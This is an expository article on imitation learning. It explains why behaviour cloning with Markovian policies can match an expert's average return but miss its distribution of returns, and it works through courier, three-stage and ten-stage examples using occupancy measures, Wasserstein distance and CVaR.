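# Why Markovian imitators can miss an expert's return distribution, even with large demonstration datasets

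## Imitation learning, memory in policies, and return distributions

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of a person or another system performing it. The demonstrator is called the expert, and the learned decision rule is called the imitator. The approach suits tasks that are easier to show than to describe. For example, Foster, Block and Misra note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that it is often easy to demonstrate a robotic grasp but hard to write a scoring rule that would produce it. Engineers have used imitation learning for self-driving cars, helicopters, robot arms and game-playing programs, and training language models on human text also fits the definition. A common way to collect the recordings is teleoperation, such as having a person steer a robot or simulated character with a keyboard or joystick (*An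 Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025).

### The decision problem

The standard model of a task with many successive decisions is the Markov decision process. In a courier's shift of ten legs, for example, the state is the junction where the courier stands, the action is the road the courier takes next, and the stage is the number of the current leg, from 1 to the horizon H = 10. For each state, action and stage, the model has transition probabilities, which are the chances of arriving at each possible next junction, and a fixed reward between 0 and 1, which might be the courier's fee for that leg. The process is called "Markov" because, given the current state, stage and action, earlier events don't affect the transition probabilities.

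An episode is one run through all ten legs, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that episode. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, so it lies between 0 and H. The return varies between episodes because the transitions, and possibly the courier's choices, are random. The expected return is its long-run average, and the return distribution gives the probability of each possible return. Most imitation learning research has tried to match the expert's expected return. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) proposed matching the entire distribution in the setting just described, with finitely many states and actions.

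The theory also often uses the occupancy measure, which is the probability, at each stage, of being in a given state and taking a given action. It shows how often the courier is at the bridge on leg five and turns left, but not how often that follows a particular route on legs one and two.

### Policies with and without memory

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A Markovian policy uses only the current state and stage. A history-dependent policy, which most papers call non-Markovian, may also use earlier states and actions. Markovian policies are the history-dependent policies that do not use this extra information.

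An expert can be non-Markovian even in a Markovian environment. Suppose that on leg five the courier reaches a bridge, with a safe road on one side and a risky shortcut on the other. The courier takes the shortcut when earnings so far are poor and the safe road when they are good. The roads and their odds are the same in both cases, so the choice depends on the past, through the accumulated reward (the sum collected so far in the episode). A courier who wanted only the highest expected return would not need to consider the past, because some Markovian policy always attains that maximum. But people want other things as well, and it can be rational for a courier with rent due tonight to gamble when earnings are poor.

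Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, define the environment as Markovian but allow the expert to be non-Markovian. They hold that human experts are "inevitably non-Markovian" because people draw on what they did a moment ago and on preferences that no recording captures. This is an assertion, but some measurements are consistent with it. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found on a suite of 90 simulated robot tasks that the camera image from ten steps earlier predicted a human demonstrator's action better than the current image did. In robotics, an expert may be using memory or reacting to something present that the robot's camera misses. In either case, the current image is not enough to account for the action.

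The literature uses "Markovian" in two senses. Here, as in Lazzati and Metelli, a Markovian policy may depend on the stage as well as the state. Other papers use the term only for stationary policies, which depend on the state alone. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) use this narrower sense in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* and illustrate it with a process that has one state and two actions, "continue" and "stop". An expert who continues four times and then stops always produces episodes of five steps. A stationary policy cannot take into account how many steps have passed. To match the expert's average number of visits, it has to stop with probability one fifth at every step, so its episodes average five steps but last exactly five only about 8% of the time. The expert is therefore non-Markovian in the narrower sense but Markovian in the wider one, and a policy that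 depends on the stage can copy its behavior perfectly.

Practitioners tend to use policies that are Markovian in the narrow sense. Programmers often split the demonstrations into separate state-action pairs, which discards both the stage and the history, and Zeng and colleagues note that widely deployed robot policies often act on only the latest one or two camera frames. Such a policy may fail because it lacks the stage, in which case the failure is not evidence against Markovian policies in the wider sense.

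### Behavior cloning as counting

Behavior cloning treats imitation as ordinary prediction: given the situation, predict what the expert did. Foster and colleagues describe it as the dominant method for learning from a fixed set of recordings. When states and actions are few enough to list, it comes down to counting. The imitator's probability of taking action a in state s at stage h is

(demonstrations with the expert in s at stage h taking a) ÷ (demonstrations with the expert in s at stage h).

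Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, derive this formula by maximum likelihood, since among all Markovian policies the one with these shares makes the recorded actions most probable. Where no demonstration reached s at stage h, their version picks an action uniformly at random. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, get the same shares by minimizing the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to the expert's actual choice. Neural networks are commonly trained on this loss too, so counting is a fair guide to what they approximate, although a network also generalizes between states that a table of counts treats separately.

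Suppose there are recordings of 100 shifts. In 50 of them the courier passes the bridge on leg five, and in 20 of those 50 the courier takes the shortcut. The imitator then learns to take the shortcut there with probability 0.4. The courier may have taken it on exactly the shifts where earnings so far were too low, but the imitator gambles with the same probability regardless of its own earnings so far.

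With few demonstrations, the counts go wrong for a simpler reason, which is that the data may not cover every state. Xu and colleagues describe a two-stage task with two good states, equally likely at the start, where the expert's action earns 1 and any other action leads to a dead end worth nothing. There are two demonstrations, and both happen to begin in the first good state. The imitator therefore has no data for the second good state at stage 1, so it acts at random there and errs half the time. Since half of all episodes begin in that state, it makes this mistake in a quarter of episodes. Each mistake loses the full return of 2, for an average loss of 0.5.

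More data solves this second problem. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the shortfall in expected return is at most of the order of S·H²·log(N)/N, where S is the number of states and N the number of demonstrations, so it goes to zero as N grows. At the bridge, however, a million shifts would only establish more precisely that the courier takes the shortcut 40% of the time. The policy estimated from the counts converges to the expert's Markovian counterpart, which takes each action in each state and stage as often as the expert does on average. Foster and colleagues state an assumption, realizability, that would rule out this difficulty. It requires the set of candidate policies to contain the expert's own, so it is false if all the candidates are Markovian and the expert is not.

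### Measuring the difference between return distributions

To say how far the imitator's returns are from the expert's, one needs a distance between distributions. For each number x, let F(x) be the probability that the expert's return is at most x, and G(x) the same for the imitator. Plotted against x, each is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the curves:

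W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx.

One can also compute it by sorting each policy's episodes from worst to best return and averaging the absolute differences between returns at equal rank. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) proves that both calculations give the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

A steady policy returns 4 or 6 with equal probability, and a wild one returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. Their cumulative distribution curves are half a unit apart between 0 and 4 and between 6 and 10, enclosing an area of 2 in each interval, and they coincide between 4 and 6. So W is 4, in the same units as the return. Pairing the episodes by rank gives the same answer, since the returns differ by 4 in both the worse half and the better half.

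This measure is appealing in large part because of its units. Total variation, a common alternative, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Under total variation, a policy that always earns a return of 5 is as far from one that always earns 5.01 as from one that always earns 10.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) describes the low end of a single return distribution. At level c, it is the average return over the worst fraction c of episodes. At level 0.5, the wild policy has a CVaR of 0 and the steady one has a CVaR of 4. Finance papers such as *Expected Shortfall* reverse the sign so that losses are positive. When one outcome straddles the cutoff, *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* counts only as much of it as the level requires. For example, if a policy returns 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise, the worst fifth of its episodes is half zeros and half tens,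 so CVaR at level 0.2 is 5. Averaging over every episode at or below the cutoff would include all the tens and give 9.

The table adds a third policy, lopsided, which returns 2 a quarter of the time and 6 otherwise.

| Policy | Expected return | Variance | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.25 | Wasserstein distance from steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Lopsided | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
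| Wild | 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The steady and lopsided cases have the same expected return and the same CVaR at level 0.5, but differ in their worst 25% of returns. Earlier work on risk-sensitive imitation matched an expected return and a CVaR like these, which is one reason Lazzati and Metelli call for matching the whole distribution.

A small Wasserstein distance controls all the other columns. Lazzati and Metelli show that if it is at most e, then

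- expected returns differ by at most e;
- CVaRs at level c differ by at most e/c;
- variances differ by at most 4He.

The bound on expected returns holds because the difference between two averages is the signed area between the curves, where areas with F above G and areas with F below G count with opposite signs. Its size is therefore at most the total area. For steady and wild, the two areas of 2 cancel, so the averages agree even though the distance is 4. For CVaR, the comparison by rank covers only the worst fraction c of episodes. The differences there add up to at most e, so their average over that fraction is at most e/c. The variance is the average squared return minus the square of the average return, and if returns lie between 0 and H, each of these terms can change by at most 2He.

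For steady and wild, the variance bound allows a difference of 160, while the actual difference is 24. The CVaR bound can be exact, but it is weak for rare outcomes, where one might want it most. For example, if one policy always returns 5 and another returns 0 in 1% of episodes and 5 in the rest, the Wasserstein distance between their return distributions is only 0.05. Yet in the worst 1% of episodes their returns differ by 5, which is 0.05 divided by 0.01. Someone who cares about rare disasters therefore needs a very small Wasserstein distance. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) places CVaR in a family of risk measures, several of them standard in finance, that change little when the Wasserstein distance is small.

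Behavior cloning has two sources of error. The first, restriction bias, is the Wasserstein distance between the return distributions of the expert and its Markovian counterpart. The second, estimation error, comes from having finitely many demonstrations and shrinks as they accumulate, while the restriction bias stays the same. The counterpart matches the expert's action frequencies, but some other Markovian policy might come closer to the expert's return distribution. The smallest distance that any Markovian policy attains is the minimum Markovian error, which by definition cannot exceed the restriction bias.

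Two policies can earn the same average return but differ in how often they do badly. A Markovian imitator can always match a history-dependent expert's average, but on some tasks no Markovian imitator comes close to the expert's distribution of returns. For example, a courier who gambles only when behind may earn the same over a year as an imitator that gambles equally often but at random, yet the imitator may have many more days when it earns almost nothing. The question is when such a gap arises and how large it can get, regardless of how many demonstrations are available.

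## Theory: why a Markovian imitator can match the average return

For any expert, even one that uses the full history, there is a Markovian policy that visits each state and takes each action there as often as the expert does at every stage. Derman and Strauch (1966) proved this for finitely many states and actions in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*. They were interested in control problems with side constraints, where the best rule may do better than any rule that depends only on the current state. They showed that a rule that depends on both the current state and the time can match the state and action frequencies of any rule that uses the full history.

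Imitation researchers more often credit Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* (1994), as Lazzati and Metelli do. Researchers usually use the theorem to justify ignoring history. For instance, *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) models an algorithm that advises a person who follows the advice only some of the time, and uses the theorem to show that advice that takes the past into account achieves no higher average return than advice that doesn't.

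### The counterpart visits the same states as the expert

Write d_h(s,a) for the expert's occupancy measure and d_h(s) for its sum over all actions, which is the probability that the expert is in state s at stage h. The Markovian counterpart then takes action a there with probability

m_h(a|s) = d_h(s,a) / d_h(s).

The courier passes the bridge on leg five in half of all shifts and takes the shortcut in a fifth of all shifts, so the ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the expert never reaches s at stage h, the ratio is undefined and any choice will do, because the counterpart never reaches s at that stage either.

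The proof that the two policies have the same occupancy measure goes forward one stage at a time. At stage 1 both start from the same distribution over states. Now assume that at some stage h both are in each state s with the same probability d_h(s). The counterpart then takes action a with probability m_h(a|s), so its probability of being in s and taking a is

d_h(s) × d_h(s,a)/d_h(s) = d_h(s,a),

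which is the expert's own. Because the environment is Markovian, the next state depends only on the current state, action and stage. With p_h(s′|s,a) for the transition probabilities, the chance of being in s′ at the next stage is therefore

d_{h+1}(s′) = Σ_{s,a} d_h(s,a) p_h(s′|s,a)

for both policies. They agree at stage h + 1, and the same step carries the agreement on to stage H. Mansour (1999), in *Markovian Policy*, gives this induction in a page of course notes.

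Suppose the shortcut leads to a traffic jam half the time and to the market the other half, while the safe road always leads to the station. By leg six, the courier has then crossed the bridge and reached the jam in 10% of shifts, the market in 10% and the station in 30%. The counterpart has the same percentages, although it chose its road by a weighted coin and the courier chose based on the day's earnings. Earnings from as early as leg one may affect which road the courier takes, but they don't affect where that road leads.

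Without that last condition, the theorem can fail. Suppose the courier listens to traffic reports that the recordings omit, and takes the shortcut only when it is clear. An imitator can copy the 40% shortcut rate and still get stuck in the jam more often than the courier, so even its average return may be wrong. The theorem covers experts who remember more than the imitator does about a fully recorded process, but not experts who observe something relevant that the recorded state leaves out.

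The counterpart must also be allowed to randomize. The courier's rule may be deterministic, but a policy without access to earnings can reproduce the frequencies only by randomizing. An imitator that always picked the courier's most common action at the bridge would never take the shortcut. Mansour (1999) notes in *The Return Function* that, for this reason, the result cannot be proved for deterministic Markovian policies.

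Finally, the counterpart is specific to one distribution of starting states, a dependence that the lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* call crucial. If couriers from a northern depot always take the shortcut, couriers from a southern depot never do, and 40% of the shifts that cross the bridge began in the north, the counterpart takes the shortcut 40% of the time. If the company then closes the southern depot, the experts will always take the shortcut, but the counterpart will still take it only 40% of the time. The counterpart is therefore guaranteed to match the average return only under the conditions in which the demonstrations were recorded.

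### Equal occupancy gives equal averages

The expected return of any policy is

J = Σ_h Σ_{s,a} d_h(s,a) r_h(s,a),

where r_h(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s at stage h. This is only the rule that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, which holds even when the terms depend on one another. If leg six pays 1 from the market, 0.5 from the station and nothing from the jam, shifts that crossed the bridge contribute 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the expected return. The figure is the same for the courier and for the counterpart, and so is every other term in the sum.

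The occupancy measure doesn't depend on the rewards, so the average returns match for every reward function. This is useful in imitation learning because the imitator usually doesn't know the expert's reward function. However, each reward must depend only on a single stage. A bonus for finishing the shift above a target depends on the whole sequence of fees, so the formula can't account for it unless the state includes the earnings so far.

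The formula also limits how much the average returns can differ when the occupancy measures agree only approximately. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference is the sum, over the stages, of the total variation distances between the two occupancy measures. A reward function produces this difference if, at each stage, it assigns 1 to every state-action pair that the expert visits more often than the imitator, and 0 to the rest. If the distance is 0.02 at each of ten stages, the average returns can differ by at most 0.2.

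### What the theorem leaves open about trajectories

Laroche and colleagues warn that two policies with the same occupancy measure may still produce different distributions of trajectories. The courier's choice at the bridge shows why. Suppose the courier uses memory only there, and takes the shortcut exactly when earnings so far are poor. Of all shifts, 20% reach the bridge with poor earnings and 30% with good earnings. The Markovian counterpart takes the shortcut in 40% of each group, and half of those trips end in the jam.

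| Probability on leg six | Courier | Markovian counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| In the jam after poor earnings | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| In the jam after good earnings | 0 | 0.06 |
| In the jam, total | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The occupancy measure contains only the bottom row, which is enough to compute the average return. The spread of returns also depends on which events occur in the same episode. Lazzati and Metelli describe a three-stage task in which the difference is large.

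### Endless episodes and continuous states

The proof above needs no further conditions for a task with a fixed horizon and finitely many states. Much of reinforcement learning instead treats episodes without a fixed end, and often multiplies a reward t steps ahead by a discount γ^t, with γ below 1. The occupancy measure then sums discounted visits over the whole episode, and a stationary policy is enough to match it. *The Fundamental Theorem* constructs such a policy from the same kind of ratio, using discounted visits in place of stage-by-stage probabilities.

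When returns are discounted, an imitator should weight each of the expert's actions by the discount at that time step. For example, suppose a process has a single state and the expert alternates between actions A and B forever, starting with A. With γ = 0.5, the discounted number of A's is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3, and the discounted number of B's is 2/3. The stationary policy that matches the expert's discounted occupancy therefore takes A two thirds of the time. Weighting all time steps equally would give one half, and so the wrong expected return whenever A and B have different rewards.

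Without discounting, a stationary policy can fail to match an expert's average return. Suppose a machine operator tosses a coin on the first day, switches the machine off for good if it lands heads, and otherwise leaves it running forever. The expected number of switch-offs is one half. A stationary policy has the same probability of switching off a running machine every day, so the expected number is 1 if that probability is positive, because the machine will certainly be switched off eventually, and 0 otherwise. A policy that depends on the date can achieve one half by tossing the coin on day one and doing nothing afterwards.

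Laroche and colleagues prove the stationary version for continuous states and for undiscounted problems, provided the occupancy measure is σ-finite. This means that one can divide the possible states and actions into countably many pieces, each with a finite expected number of visits. The operator's machine fails this condition because it spends an infinite expected number of days in one state under one action, so any piece containing that state and action has an infinite expected number of visits.

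In the later version of this work, *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023) write that the translation to continuous states "has resisted until now", which seems too strong for discounted problems. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, already state the result for continuous states and trace it to work by Borkar in 1988, Piunovskiy in 1997, and Feinberg and Rothblum in 2012. They add that the result can fail without discounting but still holds in absorbing processes (roughly, those that reach an end state in finite expected time). Laroche and Tachet Des Combes contribute a general treatment that also covers undiscounted problems outside that class.

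*Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) extends the result to environments that carry out each action m steps after it is chosen. For every history-dependent policy, it constructs a Markovian one with the same joint probabilities for the action carried out now and the state m steps earlier. This policy again depends on the time step.

### Estimation error and restriction bias

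Behavior cloning by counting converges to the counterpart by the law of large numbers. As the number N of independent demonstrations grows, the share that are in s at stage h and take action a approaches d_h(s,a), and the share that are in s at stage h approaches d_h(s). Their ratio therefore approaches m_h(a|s) wherever the expert goes with positive probability. With 50 recorded bridge crossings, the estimate of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.07. A million shifts give about 500,000 crossings, which reduces the standard error to about 0.0007. Rarely visited states need more demonstrations, but the chance that all N demonstrations miss such a state, (1 − d_h(s))^N, also goes to zero.

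As the imitator's action probabilities converge to those of the expert's Markovian counterpart, its return distribution converges to the counterpart's, whether or not that resembles the expert's. Under a Markovian policy, the probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, so it converges when the action probabilities do. Because there are finitely many trajectories, the probability of every possible return converges too.

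Writing W for the Wasserstein distance between two policies' return distributions, the triangle inequality gives

W(expert, imitator) ≤ W(expert, counterpart) + W(counterpart, imitator).

The right-hand side is the restriction bias plus the estimation error. The same inequality gives a lower bound on the total, which is the restriction bias minus the estimation error. If the restriction bias is 0.5 and the estimation error is 0.1, the imitator's distance from the expert is between 0.4 and 0.6. A small dataset can therefore, by luck, bring the imitator closer to the expert than an infinite one would. As N grows, the estimation error goes to zero and the distance approaches 0.5.

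By the occupancy theorem, the corresponding bias is zero for expected returns. As the number of demonstrations grows, the imitator's average return therefore approaches the expert's, just as it would if the imitator had learned to behave like the expert. The gap between them would level off above zero only under a measure that captures more than the average return.

A neural network trained on the logarithmic loss has the same target if it receives the state and stage and is flexible enough, because the counterpart's probabilities minimize the expected loss among Markovian policies. Leaving out the stage changes the target. Suppose a courier's shift has two legs, and the courier always waits at the depot on leg one and leaves on leg two. Pooling the legs gives a policy that leaves the depot with probability one half. In half its shifts, this policy is on the road at the start of leg two,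 when the courier is always at the depot. A stationary imitator may therefore also miss the average return in a task with a fixed horizon.

### Imitation methods that match occupancy

Two influential methods target the expert's occupancy measure without counting actions state by state. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's apprenticeship learning (2004) assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. For a driver, the features might be speed and distance to the car ahead. The algorithm searches for behavior whose average feature totals match the expert's. Those totals are sums over the occupancy measure, and the expected return is their weighted sum. If the totals match, the expected return therefore matches too, whatever the weights are.

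Their algorithm produces several policies, which can be combined by drawing one at random at the start of each episode. The combination is history-dependent because the agent has to remember which policy it drew. By the occupancy theorem, a single Markovian policy achieves the same average return. But if the combination drives cautiously on half of its trips and recklessly on the other half, the Markovian policy may switch between the two within a single trip.

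Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains two neural networks against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the imitator's, and the imitator's policy learns to make them indistinguishable. In the standard form, the discriminator receives one pair at a time and isn't told which pairs come from the same episode. Even a perfect discriminator couldn't distinguish the Markovian counterpart from the expert, because their pairs have the same distribution.

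Lazzati and Metelli trace the field's focus on Markovian policies to the observations that matching the expert's occupancy also matches its expected return for any reward, and that Markovian policies can match any occupancy. Both are correct, so a researcher who cares only about the expected return can safely use Markovian policies. Lazzati and Metelli point out that when Santara and colleagues (2018) and Lacotte and colleagues (2019) added CVaR to the objective, their algorithms still produced Markovian policies, although these results do not cover CVaR.

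### Matching each time step in continuous control

Robots have continuous positions and controls, so a learner cannot count visits to each state, and small errors can push the robot into situations that no demonstration covers. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless gives a guarantee for almost any demonstrator, including non-Markovian ones. Its running example is a person steering a robot around an obstacle, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. The person remembers the choice and sticks to it. Block and colleagues say this makes even the idea of an expert policy hard to formulate.

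The imitator that Block and colleagues study takes a short window of recent states and controls as input and generates several steps at once, so its memory is limited but it is not strictly Markovian. Each step is a small feedback rule that steers the robot back toward the intended path, so slight deviations shrink. The analysis assumes that such stabilizing rules are available for every demonstration. For the linear rules in the main analysis, this requires smooth dynamics. Block and colleagues name contact, as when a robot touches an object, as an outstanding challenge.

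The imitator tries to learn the expert's distribution of chunks given the recent window, averaged over everything earlier. This is the Markovian counterpart with the window in place of the state. Block and colleagues show that if the imitator learned this target exactly, its distribution of states and controls would equal the expert's at every time step. If it learns the target only approximately, they bound the error by the sum of the prediction errors over the chunks, plus a term for how abruptly the policy changes between nearby observations. Errors therefore add up at most linearly with the number of chunks. As in the finite case, the policy needs an input that tracks how far the episode has progressed. Block and colleagues acknowledge that robot policies usually lack this input in practice, and that their theorem requires it for arbitrary experts.

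The paper's formal loss compares the imitator with the expert at each time step separately. At each step, it pairs the imitator's episodes with the expert's as favorably as possible and takes the share of pairs whose states or controls differ by more than a tolerance ε. The loss is the largest such share over all time steps. Since the pairing may change from one step to the next, the loss can be zero even when the two produce different trajectories. This makes it weaker than the informal result in the introduction, which bounds the chance that expert and imitator trajectories disagree at some time and could be read as a claim about whole trajectories. The formal loss still limits the difference in average cost, for costs that add up over time steps and change gradually with the state and control.

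For whole trajectories, Block and colleagues also require the expert's memory to be no longer than the imitator's observation window, and they report that their stronger conditions are necessary. Adding a second obstacle to their example shows why. Suppose the expert passes both obstacles on the left in half its runs and both on the right in the rest, and the two paths merge between the obstacles for longer than the window. When the imitator reaches the second obstacle, its window no longer shows which way it went around the first, so it goes left or right with equal probability. Its position at each time step has the same distribution as the expert's, but in half its runs it switches sides between the obstacles, which the expert never does.

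## Theory: why it can miss the distribution of returns

A Markovian imitator can match the expert's average return but miss the distribution of returns, which also depends on which rewards occur together in an episode. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the error in this distribution can be sizeable with only three stages, and that on some tasks every Markovian policy has a sizeable error.

### A three-stage task

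In their task, the agent receives no reward at stage 1 and moves to one of two states with equal probability, whatever it does. At stage 2, one of these states gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, again whatever the agent does, and both lead to the same third state. There, at stage 3, the agent either collects a reward of 1 or skips it.

The expert skips the reward if it already has 1 and collects it otherwise, so its return is always 1.

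A Markovian policy sees only the third state and the stage number, and these are the same after either result of the coin flip. All it can do is skip with some fixed probability q. Its return is then

- 0 with probability q/2, when the coin flip paid nothing and the policy skips;
- 1 with probability 1/2;
- 2 with probability (1 − q)/2, when the coin flip paid and the policy also collects.

The expert's cumulative distribution curve jumps from 0 to 1 at a return of 1. The Markovian policy's curve has height q/2 between 0 and 1, and height (1 + q)/2 between 1 and 2. The area between the curves is

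W = q/2 + [1 − (1 + q)/2] = q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2.

A lower q means fewer zeros and equally many more twos, so the distance stays at 0.5 for every q.

| Policy | Expected return | Variance | CVaR at 0.25 | Wasserstein distance from expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always collect (q = 0) | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Counterpart (q = 1/2) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always skip (q = 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

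The expert skips in half of all episodes, so its Markovian counterpart has q = 1/2. The counterpart matches the expert's average return, but it ends a quarter of its episodes with zero return, which the expert never does.

In the same task, no Markovian policy can match even the expert's expected return and one CVaR together. At level 0.25, the CVaR of a Markovian policy is 1 − 2q for q up to 1/2, and 0 above that. It equals the expert's CVaR only at q = 0, whereas the expected returns agree only at q = 1/2. The algorithms of Santara and colleagues and Lacotte and colleagues therefore could not match this expert on both measures.

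This expert may seem peculiar because it turns down a free reward. The policy that always collects never does worse than the expert and does better half the time, yet its Wasserstein distance is also 0.5, because the distance measures how much the returns differ, not whether they are worse. The expert's behavior makes more sense if the numbers count doses of a drug and the right total is one. The proposition is about what Markovian policies can represent, not how often real experts behave like this.

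### Covariance between stages

The variance of a sum shows where the error comes from. If r_h is the reward at stage h, then

Var(return) = Σ_h Var(r_h) + 2 Σ_{h<k} Cov(r_h, r_k).

The covariance of two rewards is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when high rewards tend to occur together, and negative when a high reward at one stage tends to occur with a low one at the other. The variance at a single stage depends only on how often each reward occurs there, so the counterpart has the same single-stage variances as the expert. The occupancy measure doesn't determine the covariances, because they depend on how rewards at two stages occur together. Any difference in the variance of their returns must therefore come from the covariances.

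In the three-stage task, the rewards at stages 2 and 3 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability for both the expert and the counterpart, so each reward has variance 1/4. The expert never receives both rewards, so the average of their product is 0 and their covariance is 0 − 1/4 = −1/4. The variance of the expert's return is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 − 2/4 = 0. The counterpart's two rewards are independent, so their covariance is 0 and the variance of its return is 1/2.

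Rewards at different stages can still covary under a Markovian policy, because the state can carry information forward. For example, a traffic jam that lasts for two legs lowers the courier's fees on both under any policy. If each reward depends only on the state, the counterpart and the expert have the same covariances between neighboring stages, because the probability of being in s, taking a and arriving in s′ is d_h(s,a) p_h(s′|s,a) for both. Their covariances can then differ only between stages at least two apart.

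The general restriction is that under a Markovian policy, once the current state and stage are given, the rewards still to come are independent of the rewards already earned. In the three-stage task, the two paths merge before the choice, so nothing about the first reward can influence the second. (If the state included the accumulated reward, the paths would not merge.)

However, equal variances don't guarantee equal distributions. The courier in the earlier example uses the shortcut at the bridge only when earnings are poor, which happens at 40% of crossings. Suppose poor earnings are 1 and good earnings are 3, and the return includes everything earned up to the end of leg six. That leg pays 0.5 after the safe road, and 0 or 1 with equal probability after the shortcut, so both roads pay 0.5 on average. The fee on leg six therefore has zero covariance with earlier earnings for both the courier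 and the counterpart. Both have an expected return of 2.7 and a variance of 1.06, but their returns are distributed differently, as follows.

| Return | Courier | Markovian counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.12 |

If the rent is 2, the courier can pay it after 80% of these shifts and the counterpart after 68%. The courier gambles exactly when a safe fee would leave it short. The counterpart often takes the safe fee in that position, and gambles on some days when the rent is already covered. The Wasserstein distance between their return distributions is 0.24, but comparing only the averages and variances would not reveal the difference.

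### Two opposite experts with the same counterpart

The three-stage counterpart is more variable than its expert. An example with a single state and ten stages shows that a counterpart can also be less variable than its expert. The figures are calculated from the definitions above, not taken from a published paper.

At each of ten stages, the agent either collects 1 or skips and gets 0. Two experts each choose their first action by flipping a fair coin. The alternating expert then switches action at every stage, so its return is always 5. The repeating expert keeps its first action throughout, so its return is either 0 or 10.

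At any given stage, both experts collect in half of their episodes. They therefore have the same occupancy measure and the same Markovian counterpart, which tosses a new coin at every stage.

| Policy | Expected return | Variance | CVaR at 0.1 | Wasserstein distance from counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating expert | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.23 |
| Repeating expert | 5 | 25 | 0 | 3.77 |
| Counterpart | 5 | 2.5 | 2.34 | 0 |

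The single-stage variances add up to 10 × 1/4 = 2.5 in all three rows. The counterpart's choices are independent, so their covariances are zero. For the repeating expert, each of the 45 pairs of stages has covariance 1/4, which adds 2 × 45/4 = 22.5. For the alternating expert, 25 pairs of stages are an odd number of steps apart and have covariance −1/4, while the other 20 pairs have covariance 1/4. Doubling the sum of these covariances gives −2.5, which cancels the single-stage variances.

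The distance from the alternating expert is the average absolute difference between 5 and the number of heads in ten tosses, or about 1.23. The distance from the repeating expert comes from pairing the worse half of the counterpart's episodes with returns of 0 and the better half with returns of 10. The worse half averages 5 − 1.23 = 3.77, and the better half averages 3.77 below 10, so the distance is about 3.77.

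So a Markovian imitator can be either riskier or safer than its expert. An imitator of the alternating expert sometimes has a bad episode that the expert would have avoided. The repeating expert always returns one of the extremes, 0 or 10, but its imitator does so in only about 0.2% of episodes.

These two experts have the most and least variable returns possible for this occupancy measure. Researchers in insurance and financial risk have studied the same question of how variable a sum can be when we know the distribution of each term but not how the terms depend on one another. As *Extremal Dependence Concepts* (2015) explains, the variance is largest when the terms are comonotonic, meaning that they rise and fall together, as the repeating expert's rewards do. It is smallest when the terms form a "joint mix", meaning that their sum is constant, as the alternating expert's rewards do.

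Longer episodes widen the gap. *Extreme Negative Dependence and Risk Aggregation* (2014) compares sums of n identically distributed terms, whose variance grows in proportion to n² if the terms are comonotonic but can stay below a fixed bound if they offset one another strongly enough. The counterpart's variance, n/4, lies between these cases. With 100 stages, where returns run from 0 to 100, its Wasserstein distance is about 3.98 from the alternating expert and 46.02 from the repeating expert. As episodes lengthen, the first distance grows roughly with the square root of the number of stages, so it becomes small relative to episode length, while the second approaches half of the full range.

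The example also shows that giving the imitator memory may not be enough. The two experts in the ten-stage task are 5 apart but have the same occupancy measure. A learning method that receives only this measure must produce the same policy for both, so by the triangle inequality its policy is at least 2.5 away from one of them, even if the policy can use the full history. The method also needs to know which actions came from the same episode.

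### Pooled demonstrations

Ordinary data collection can produce the same recordings as the repeating expert. Suppose two people demonstrate the ten-stage task, and one always collects while the other always skips. Each follows a stationary Markovian policy, and behavior cloning could copy either of them perfectly from a single recording. If a researcher mixes equal numbers of their recordings, an episode drawn from the mixture is either all collecting or all skipping, with equal probability, as it is for the repeating expert. An imitator trained on the mixture learns to switch between collecting and skipping within an episode, which neither person did.

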